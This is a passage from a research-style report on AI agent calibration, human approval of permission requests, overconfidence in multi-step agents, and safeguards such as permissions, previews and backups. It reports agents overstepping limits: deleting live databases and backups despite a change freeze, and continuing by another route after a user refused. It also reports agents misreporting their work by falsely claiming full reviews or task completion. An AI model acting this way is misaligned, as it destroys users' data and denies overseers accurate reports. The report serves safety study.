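| Run only scores above a threshold of 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | −32 |
| Confirm, then run the original program | 68 | 31 | 37 | −6 | −80 |
| Confirm, then parse the paraphrase again | 68 | 40 | 28 | +12 | −44 |

Half of the programs above the threshold were right, which is about what you would expect from calibrated scores between 0.4 and 0.6. But a threshold of 0.40 is very permissive, and makes sense only if a wrong program does less harm than a right one does good.

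The judges accepted 31 of the 33 right programs, so confirmation recovered nearly all the right programs that a threshold would have rejected. But they also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Some of those may have been harmless, because the study counted a program as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The other mistaken approvals were largely due to the paraphrases. The translating model can produce a fluent sentence that doesn't match the program, and it can give the same paraphrase to two programs that differ in a small but important way. If a program cancels a whole series of meetings and the paraphrase is "cancel my meeting with Dana", even a careful user will approve it.

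Parsing the accepted paraphrase again cut the number of wrong programs to 28, probably because the paraphrase is tidier than what the user typed. However, the system then runs a new program that nobody has confirmed, since the judge approved only the paraphrase. On these figures, the exchange was worthwhile at $L = 1$. Its benefit disappears at about $L = 1.4$, and above 2 it loses more than the simple threshold does. At $L = 3$, the best policy was to refuse all 100 programs, and comparing their scores with the execution threshold of 0.75 would have led to the same decision.

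In a second study, people chose from a list of up to ten paraphrases or rewrote the request themselves, which they did for seven of 100 requests. For the other 93, their choices fixed five wrong programs and broke four correct ones, a net gain of one. The lists helped least at medium confidence, where people often saw several sentences that seemed to mean the same thing. Asking a user to choose between two options is useful only if the user can see how they differ.

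### Approval as a habit

People working with a coding agent see permission requests all day, usually in the middle of something else, whereas the judges in 2023 only had to compare sentences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. To measure how well people review, an experiment has to include requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked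 89% of them.

Fatigue explains part of this. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even early on they let about five out of six through, so asking less often would not have been enough. Testers in a practice environment also have less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. The true figure for working developers could therefore be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

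Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. A difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

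In the same survey, 57% of respondents wanted an agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals may come from tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

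*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rises to over 40% as users gain experience, though experienced users also interrupt it more often. The Decoder, covering the same research, reports that 87% of actions on simple tasks have some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, so human oversight depends heavily on how well the model detects its own uncertainty.

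### Fewer requests and better ones

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, and a calibrated score could make this possible by limiting questions to the doubtful cases. The best test of whether people answer better when asked less often had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

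| Who decided | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed on ten actions | 10.0 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Rules the person set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 129 seconds |

When people were asked to approve every action, each request took them about eight seconds. Cutting the number of requests by 40% or more saved little time and did not make people stricter. People in the third group could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that came up.

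That last figure partly reflects who was asked. People who had chosen "never" for private data did not see a request to read private messages, so those who did see it may have been more relaxed to begin with. Some of the excess actions were also fairly helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which everyone in the third group who was asked allowed. No real money or messages were involved, and 18 actions may be too few to cause fatigue. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over months of use, but it doesn't support one either.

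The content of an approval request probably matters more. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains.

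People may make better decisions when they are asked about something they can judge. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because plans are partly a matter of taste. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their files were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands.

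For the Dana request, a good question would list the meetings by date and title and mark any that repeat. The assistant can get that list by searching the calendar, without relying on a model to paraphrase its own program. A similar list would have mattered even more at PocketOS, where the agent mistakenly believed that a storage volume belonged only to staging. If it had asked "Shall I delete the staging volume?", the obvious answer would have been yes, because a question based on a mistaken belief passes the mistake on to the person. Listing the environments that use the volume would have exposed the mistake.

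### How careful the person has to be

The reliability of the reply can go straight into the loss matrix. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe actions that a person approves when asked, and suppose the system then does as it is told. Asking about an unsafe action costs 1 for the question plus $20a$ for the harm that follows, so Derner's value of 2 assumes that $a$ is 0.05. For an instruction that is either clear or unsafe, the system should ask when

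$$\frac{1+20a}{4+20a} < p_{\text{clear}} < \frac{19-20a}{20-20a}.$$

The table uses approval rates from the studies above. The wrong calendar programs and the excess purchases were far less harmful than the unsafe actions Derner considers, so the rows illustrate how much the reply matters but are not recommended settings.

| Share of bad actions approved | Where the figure comes from | Ask when the chance of "clear" is |
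|---|---|---|
| 5% | The assumption in Derner's matrix | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| 40% | Yan, every action approved by hand | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| 55% | Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, paraphrases | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| 67% | Yan, actions set to "ask" | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| 86% | Anthropic's paid testers | Never |

As people review actions less carefully, the range of confidence in which the system should ask them narrows from both ends, and it disappears when they approve 70% of unsafe actions. Beyond that point, the system should execute when its confidence is above 5/6 and refuse when it is below, as it would if it had nobody to ask. Most of the narrowing happens at the lower end, where the system should refuse doubtful instructions instead of passing them to someone who will probably approve them.

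A system can still refuse an instruction after a person approves it. CATWAY adds the person's reply to the instruction, estimates the four probabilities again and then either executes or refuses. In Derner's tests, it asked about an unsafe instruction only three times in 852 decisions. Each time, the scripted reply was "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead," and CATWAY refused. Three cases are too few to measure how well this works, and real people may argue more persuasively than the script.

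## Overconfidence in agents that take many steps

A coding agent may run fifty commands before anyone looks at the result. If it gets each command right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes about 60% of such tasks correctly.

### How errors add up

That figure is 0.99 raised to the 50th power. The table gives the chance of a flawless run for other lengths and accuracy levels.

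| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.737 | 0.218 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 |

To finish 90% of fifty-step tasks, an agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step. Small errors in confidence also grow with the number of steps. An agent that states 0.99 confidence at each step but is right only 97% of the time would predict that it finishes about 60% of fifty-step tasks, when it would actually finish about 22%.

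The multiplication assumes that errors are independent. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, 99% of the tasks would succeed. If no run ever contained more than one error, only 50% would. The agent is right 99% of the time at each step in both cases, so accuracy per step can't settle the question. The exact rule uses a different probability for each step $t$ of the $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right}).$$

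In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Lin and colleagues found that errors clustered in the same runs for both models they tested. Multiplying the average accuracies therefore underestimated success for all but the shortest stretches, so this kind of clustering can't explain why agents overestimate their chances of success.

The calculation also assumes that no error can be repaired. If the agent notices and fixes 80% of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing fifty steps without one rises from 60% to 90%. Such repairs are common. For example, an agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and tries again.

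An agent can't recover from an action that nobody can undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. If one of the fifty steps is a permanent deletion, its 1% risk of error stays the same however good the agent is at fixing its other mistakes. Mistaken deletions then cause only about a tenth of the failed tasks, but they may cause all of the permanent damage.

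### Errors that the agent doesn't notice

An agent must notice a mistake before it can repair it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes. The simulator sometimes interfered without giving an error message, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, but the agent could usually see the change in its next image. In each round, the agent reported whether its last action had advanced the task, set it back or changed nothing.

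The models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and often missed setbacks. In one run, DeepSeek's model picked up a mop and then lost it. It reported "no change" with 99% confidence because it focused on the failed mopping and not on the missing mop. Another model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was lying on the floor.

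These mistakes carried over into the agents' forecasts. After wrongly reporting progress, all eight models became more confident, on average, in their existing forecast of the outcome. When a false report coincided with a changed forecast, the predicted share of the task completed rose by about 31 points, while forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

Software can mislead an agent in the same way. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro that had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers forged a reply saying that the return had succeeded, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order. Across the altered tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% of those Opus runs and 58% of those Sonnet runs had failed. The researchers built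 these tasks to be hard, so the rates are probably lower on ordinary websites.

### The task and the next command

A confidence score can be calibrated for whether an agent completes a task but useless for judging whether a single step, such as a deletion, is right. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 maintenance jobs and gives each job a confidence of 0.95. Twenty of the jobs involve deleting a storage volume, and the agent picks the wrong volume in ten of them. The score is perfectly calibrated for jobs, but only half the deletions are right. A system that used this score with an execution threshold of 0.9 would run all twenty deletions.

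A task can count as a success even if the agent did damage. Coding benchmarks run a project's tests, which would still pass if the agent had also deleted the user's photographs. Low confidence in the task also doesn't mean that every step is risky. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing a bug can be nearly certain that reading the log file is harmless, so there is no reason to stop it from doing so.

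Researchers mostly measure confidence in the whole task because the right next step is hard to define. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be correct at the same moment. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as right if the task can still succeed after it. The multiplication rule then holds by definition, but nobody can observe this during the run.

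A deletion is easier to judge than most steps an agent takes, because someone can check whether it removed only what the user wanted removed. People may still disagree about whether it was the best next step.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of an agent's confidence in a whole task. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems in which the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code, but not run anything.

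Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the problem description and the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards it saw the finished *patch* (the set of changes to the code). In one version it had to judge whether the patch was right, and in another it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | Mean estimate after looking for bugs |
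|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is far too high. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or more, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3. Using the model's own success rate as the estimate for every task would have given a better Brier score than any of these estimates did.

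The estimates also did little to separate solved tasks from failed ones. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

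For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini, none of these differences is statistically significant, so it would be unwise to design a system around them. The overconfidence, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

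Confidence usually fell as the agents worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But it fell on both solved and failed tasks, and slightly further on the solved ones, so a system that stopped Claude when its confidence dropped would have ended runs that were going to succeed. Gemini's estimates became better at separating solved tasks from failed ones as the run went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

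### Why a finished patch looks right

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see a finished patch focus on how plausible it looks and less on how hard the task was. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent initially gave a 45% chance of success. It named the main risk, that the coding agent would have to know an exact internal name without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

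The averages only partly support this explanation. GPT's average estimate was slightly higher after the work than before it, while Gemini's and Claude's were lower. The averages rose more clearly between the last estimate during the work and the review afterwards, from 47% to 73% for GPT, 67% to 77% for Gemini and 17% to 61% for Claude. Part of that rise may come from the instructions, which told the agent watching a run, but not the ordinary reviewer, to look for signs of confusion.

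Asking the reviewer to find bugs counteracts the effect because the reviewer must look for reasons the patch might fail. In a task on a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer approved a one-line addition with 85% confidence. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave 25%. This patch also failed. Bug-hunting cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

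For GPT, the same improvement was available with almost no extra work. Bug-hunting lowered its estimates by about 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it did little to separate the two. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates must lie close to 35%, so they would be little help in finding the third of patches that worked.

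Bug-hunting may have helped the other two models tell bad patches from good ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

The three models' predictions were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction about success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

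### Agents from late 2026

The models in that study are about a year old, but newer agents are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

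The *EmbodiedMonitor* results include closed models from the main American companies. The table shows their AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones.

| Model | Final outcome, before starting | Effect of the last action | Final outcome, during the run | Final outcome, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
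| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

These figures are much better than those for the coding agents, but the tasks ranged from waving a hand to cleaning a floor and then sitting down, so the hard ones were easy to recognise. For four of these five models, confidence was least informative about the effect of a single action, the judgement closest to the one a deletion requires. All eight models in the study were overconfident overall. Yang and colleagues reduced ECE for every model by recalibrating the scores, but for Gemini's reports on single actions, recalibration gave them all nearly the same score.

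More thinking time may not reduce agents' overconfidence much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores agents predicted for their own work with the scores they got. The amount of reasoning made virtually no difference to their overconfidence, but giving them more information about the task reduced it.

Most users see only the agent's closing message, not a confidence score. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked twelve models to review sets of files. Eight were closed frontier models running in their makers' own command-line tools. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final message or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents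 that had read everything.

### Search results and error messages

An agent's tools affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web-style search with a code interpreter, which runs Python and returns the result. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without a tool, with a tool it had only been told about, and after training to use the tool. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

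| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told about the tool | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using Python made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as evidence that it has found the answer. A faulty Python program often stops with an error, which signals to the model that something is wrong.

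This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the questions differed along with the tools. Confidence on the maths questions also started at 0.97, which left little room for it to rise. Even with Python, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still close to 0.9. Xuan and colleagues also group SQL with the tools that check results. That fits errors the database reports, such as a misspelled column name, but when a wrong query runs without an error, SQL behaves more like a search engine.

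They then trained agents to state better numbers. The combined reward described earlier, $y - (c-y)^2$, gives 0 for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, and also 0 for a correct answer with a confidence of 0. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by failing and admitting it. On Natural Questions, training Qwen2.5-3B with this reward gave 22% accuracy, compared with 43% after ordinary training. The proposed replacement keeps correct and incorrect answers apart:

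$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The reward is always at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Stating the true probability is the best strategy only if the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. With the new reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 46% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. With Python, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and every score was for a final answer.

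### Warnings that come too late

A confidence score that becomes reliable only at the end of a run can't prevent a deletion in the middle. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models that answered hard questions by searching the web, often over twenty or more steps, and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, that confidence predicted the outcome with an average AUROC of only 0.60. The AUROC was still below 0.70 after 90% of the run, then jumped to 0.85 at the final step. Scores based on token probabilities did no better at any stage.

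Calibration was poor as well. At the halfway point, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs succeeded. Of the runs that would have been flagged for having confidence below 80%, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to changes of direction. In BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a line that the agent later drops is a poor indicator of whether the final answer is correct. Confidence and correctness were much more closely related after the last change of direction.

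The final-step result is far better than the AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues reported for reviews of finished patches. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Someone who finds the right person in a BrowseComp question can check the name against every clue, while a patch can look right and still break something in another file.

Warnings came earlier in command-line work than in web research. On 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave files and settings behind, which makes it harder to change direction, so an early problem is more likely to persist. The agents did change direction less often, which fits this explanation, but three models on one benchmark are limited evidence. If the pattern holds, it is encouraging, because these are the tasks in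 which an agent can do damage.

For web research, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final score and starting again if it is low. This was more accurate than making the agent pause and rethink partway, and took a similar number of steps. Starting again works here because searching doesn't change the web, but an agent that has deleted a database can't start again from the same place.

Some apparent early warnings may only reflect how long the run has lasted. Failed runs tend to be longer, so the number of steps alone helps predict failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training raised the AUROC of a small agent's confidence to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. The trained agent's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to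 fail, but was less reliable at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is what someone deciding whether to allow a deletion needs to know.

### Asking before acting

Some wrong actions begin with an unclear request, which an agent can recognise before acting. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two scores at each step, one for how unclear the request was and one for how confident they were in the next action. If the first score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user instead of acting. With only a confidence score, a low value could mean either a vague request or a difficult task.

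Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half of the requests. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of unclear requests it asked about. The average F1 on household tasks was 0.68 with two numbers and 0.39 with one, compared with 0.46 and 0.18 on shopping tasks.

These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that asks about every request, which would score about 0.67 because half of the requests were unclear. The two-number method matched that score on household tasks, where it chose correctly between asking and acting about 68% of the time. On shopping tasks it chose correctly about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the unclear shopping requests.

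The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents. Across all the tests, the average success rate was 28.6% when agents reported one number and 27.0% when they reported two. On a set of realistic websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev found that agents discussed at length whether the request was clear, then gave little thought to the action. Judged by whether the whole task succeeded, the agents were also overconfident about their actions on every set of tasks.

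### Scores taken before a command runs

Most of these results concern whether a whole task succeeded or a final answer was correct. The table shows when the agents gave their scores and what the researchers checked them against.

| Study | When the agent gave the score | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Before, during and after the work | Whether the whole patch worked |
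| Suvarna and colleagues | Before the work | Whether the whole task succeeded |
| Xuan and colleagues | With the final answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Li and colleagues | At every step | The final answer or whole task |
| Yang and colleagues, reports on single actions | Just after each action | What the action had changed |
| Matsnev, clarity of the request | Before each action | Whether the request lacked details |

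Matsnev's measure of clarity is the only one that both comes before an action and concerns something other than the final outcome, but it does not estimate whether the action is right. Yang and colleagues come closest to judging single actions, but their agents report after the action, when a deletion has already happened. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's internal state each time the model chooses an action, then averages those readings over the run to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

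To test an agent's confidence before destructive commands, researchers would have to record a score before each one, run the command in a disposable copy of the system, and compare what it deleted with what the user wanted deleted. This is practical because mistaken deletions affect only the copy, so the test can be repeated as often as needed. But it would take many runs, since supporting a reliability of 99% takes 299 error-free deletions, and not every task includes a deletion.

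## Calibration alongside permissions, backups and other safeguards

A company that connects an agent to its database can limit the damage from the agent's errors without knowing how confident the agent is. It can give the agent read-only access or keep a backup that the agent can't access. The added value of calibration depends on which errors these safeguards let through.

### Calibration as one metric in twelve

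Rabanser and colleagues draw their account of agent reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
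| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad are the results? | Compliance, severity of harm |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and works with files. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for customers of a simulated airline. Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Leaving out the flawed tasks made most agents look better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

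After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, above all in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. For example, an agent that fails a third of its tasks could report 67% confidence on every task, which would match its overall success rate but not show which tasks it had failed.

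Despite these trends, every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, keeping only the most confident runs was no better than keeping runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, where discrimination hadn't improved, most models could still raise their accuracy a little by dropping low-confidence answers, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so its results for any one model are noisy. The agent also rates its confidence only after it has issued a refund, so the score can't be used to stop it.

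The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety separately as

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that wipes a database in one task out of 100 scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. In a four-way average, that would lower its reliability by only 0.0025 compared with an agent that never does any harm.

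Even a separate safety score can hide how severe the violations were. An agent that makes a low-severity slip in four out of 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that wipes a database in one of them. The number of high-severity violations is more informative than the combined score, and the researchers also report violations by severity.

They also list the metrics that could have given early warning of several well-known failures. For the Replit agent's deletion of a live database, they name severity of harm and robustness to reworded instructions. They name calibration for New York City's chatbot, which misstated the law, and Air Canada's, which gave wrong information about refunds. Leaving calibration off the Replit list makes sense, because the agent broke an explicit freeze on changes.

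None of the twelve metrics covers what happens after a mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the same four dimensions and adds two. *Governability* is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. *Recoverability* is whether they can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, measured by the time to detection, the time to repair and the share of rollbacks that succeed. Two agents with identical confidence scores and error rates can differ greatly in recoverability, which depends mostly on the software around them.

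### Safeguards that need no confidence score

*Narrow permissions* block any action the agent isn't permitted to take, however confident it is. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But an assistant allowed to delete calendar events can still delete the wrong ones, and read-only database access still allows incorrect read queries. The limits must also be enforced outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. In their scheme, a separate program that the agent cannot switch off checks each proposed action against the permitted tools, targets and amounts.

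*A test environment* is a copy of the system in which a program can run without affecting anything real. Running it there reveals crashes and any damage that the copy reproduces, but not which Dana the user meant. The test also misses problems involving anything the copy leaves out, so a copy of the Windows folder without its links to the live project would have made the deletion script look safe. The agent also has to be right about which environment it is in, and at PocketOS it was wrong.

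*A preview* lists the changes before they take effect. Many databases can do this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that stays provisional until the program commits it:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE customer = 'Dana';
ROLLBACK;
```

The database reports how many rows the second line deleted, and the third line puts them back. If the user expected three bookings and the count is 340, something is wrong. A fixed row limit can catch this without a person. A preview is much worse at catching errors that affect the expected number of rows. Three bookings for the wrong Dana look like three for the right one unless the list shows details the user would recognise. People also approve much of what they see, and the data may change between the preview and the real run.

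*Backups* can restore an earlier state, whatever caused the damage. Restoring one loses any changes made since it was taken, and it can't undo an email or a notification already sent to a guest. Backups also preserve mistakes. If a program sets wrong prices on 200 products and nobody notices for a month, the recent copies contain the wrong prices too, and restoring an older one discards a month of orders. A backup that the agent can delete is hardly a safeguard, as PocketOS found when its nearest copies disappeared along with the volume.

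*Undo* reverses one action without affecting later work, as the trash folder in Google Calendar does. It is faster than restoring from a backup and people are more likely to use it, but it often has a time limit and covers only some actions.

Backups and undo work only if somebody notices the mistake. The database query that counted 2 sites instead of 213 gets past all of these safeguards. The agent had permission to run it, a test copy would return the same kind of answer, the query changed nothing that a preview could list, and there was nothing to restore. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the wrong count.

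### How undo lowers the threshold

The execution threshold $L/(1+L)$ rises with the loss from a wrong run. Undo reduces that loss. Let $D$ be the loss from a wrong run that nobody reverses, $u$ the loss from one that somebody does reverse, and $r$ the share of wrong runs that they reverse in time. Then

$$L = ru + (1-r)D.$$

In this example, a deletion has $D = 99$, so it needs a confidence of 0.99 without undo. A reversed mistake loses as much as one correct run gains, so $u = 1$. The last column gives the number of error-free test runs that would support each threshold with 95% confidence.

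| Share of mistakes reversed in time | L | Execution threshold | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.990 | 299 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.980 | 152 |
| 80% | 20.6 | 0.954 | 64 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 0.855 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.664 | 8 |

The last column may matter more than the threshold itself. Hardly any company has 299 checked deletions from its current agent, but most could collect 20. Undo therefore lets companies meet a standard of evidence that they otherwise could not.

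In the second row, the mistakes that undo fails to reverse mostly determine the threshold. Reversing half of the mistakes halves the loss but lowers the threshold by only one percentage point. When the loss is very large, the threshold stays high even with excellent undo. With $D = 9{,}999$, the deletion needs a confidence of 0.9999 without undo and about 0.99 when people reverse 99% of mistakes. Testing the lower threshold takes about 300 runs instead of 30,000.

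Estimating $r$ also requires evidence of how often users notice a wrong deletion in time, and how often the restoration then works. Restoration is fairly easy to test, since engineers can delete and restore a dummy database repeatedly. Whether users notice depends on the kind of mistake. They will probably notice a missing board meeting before Monday, but may never notice that a monthly report has lost a row.

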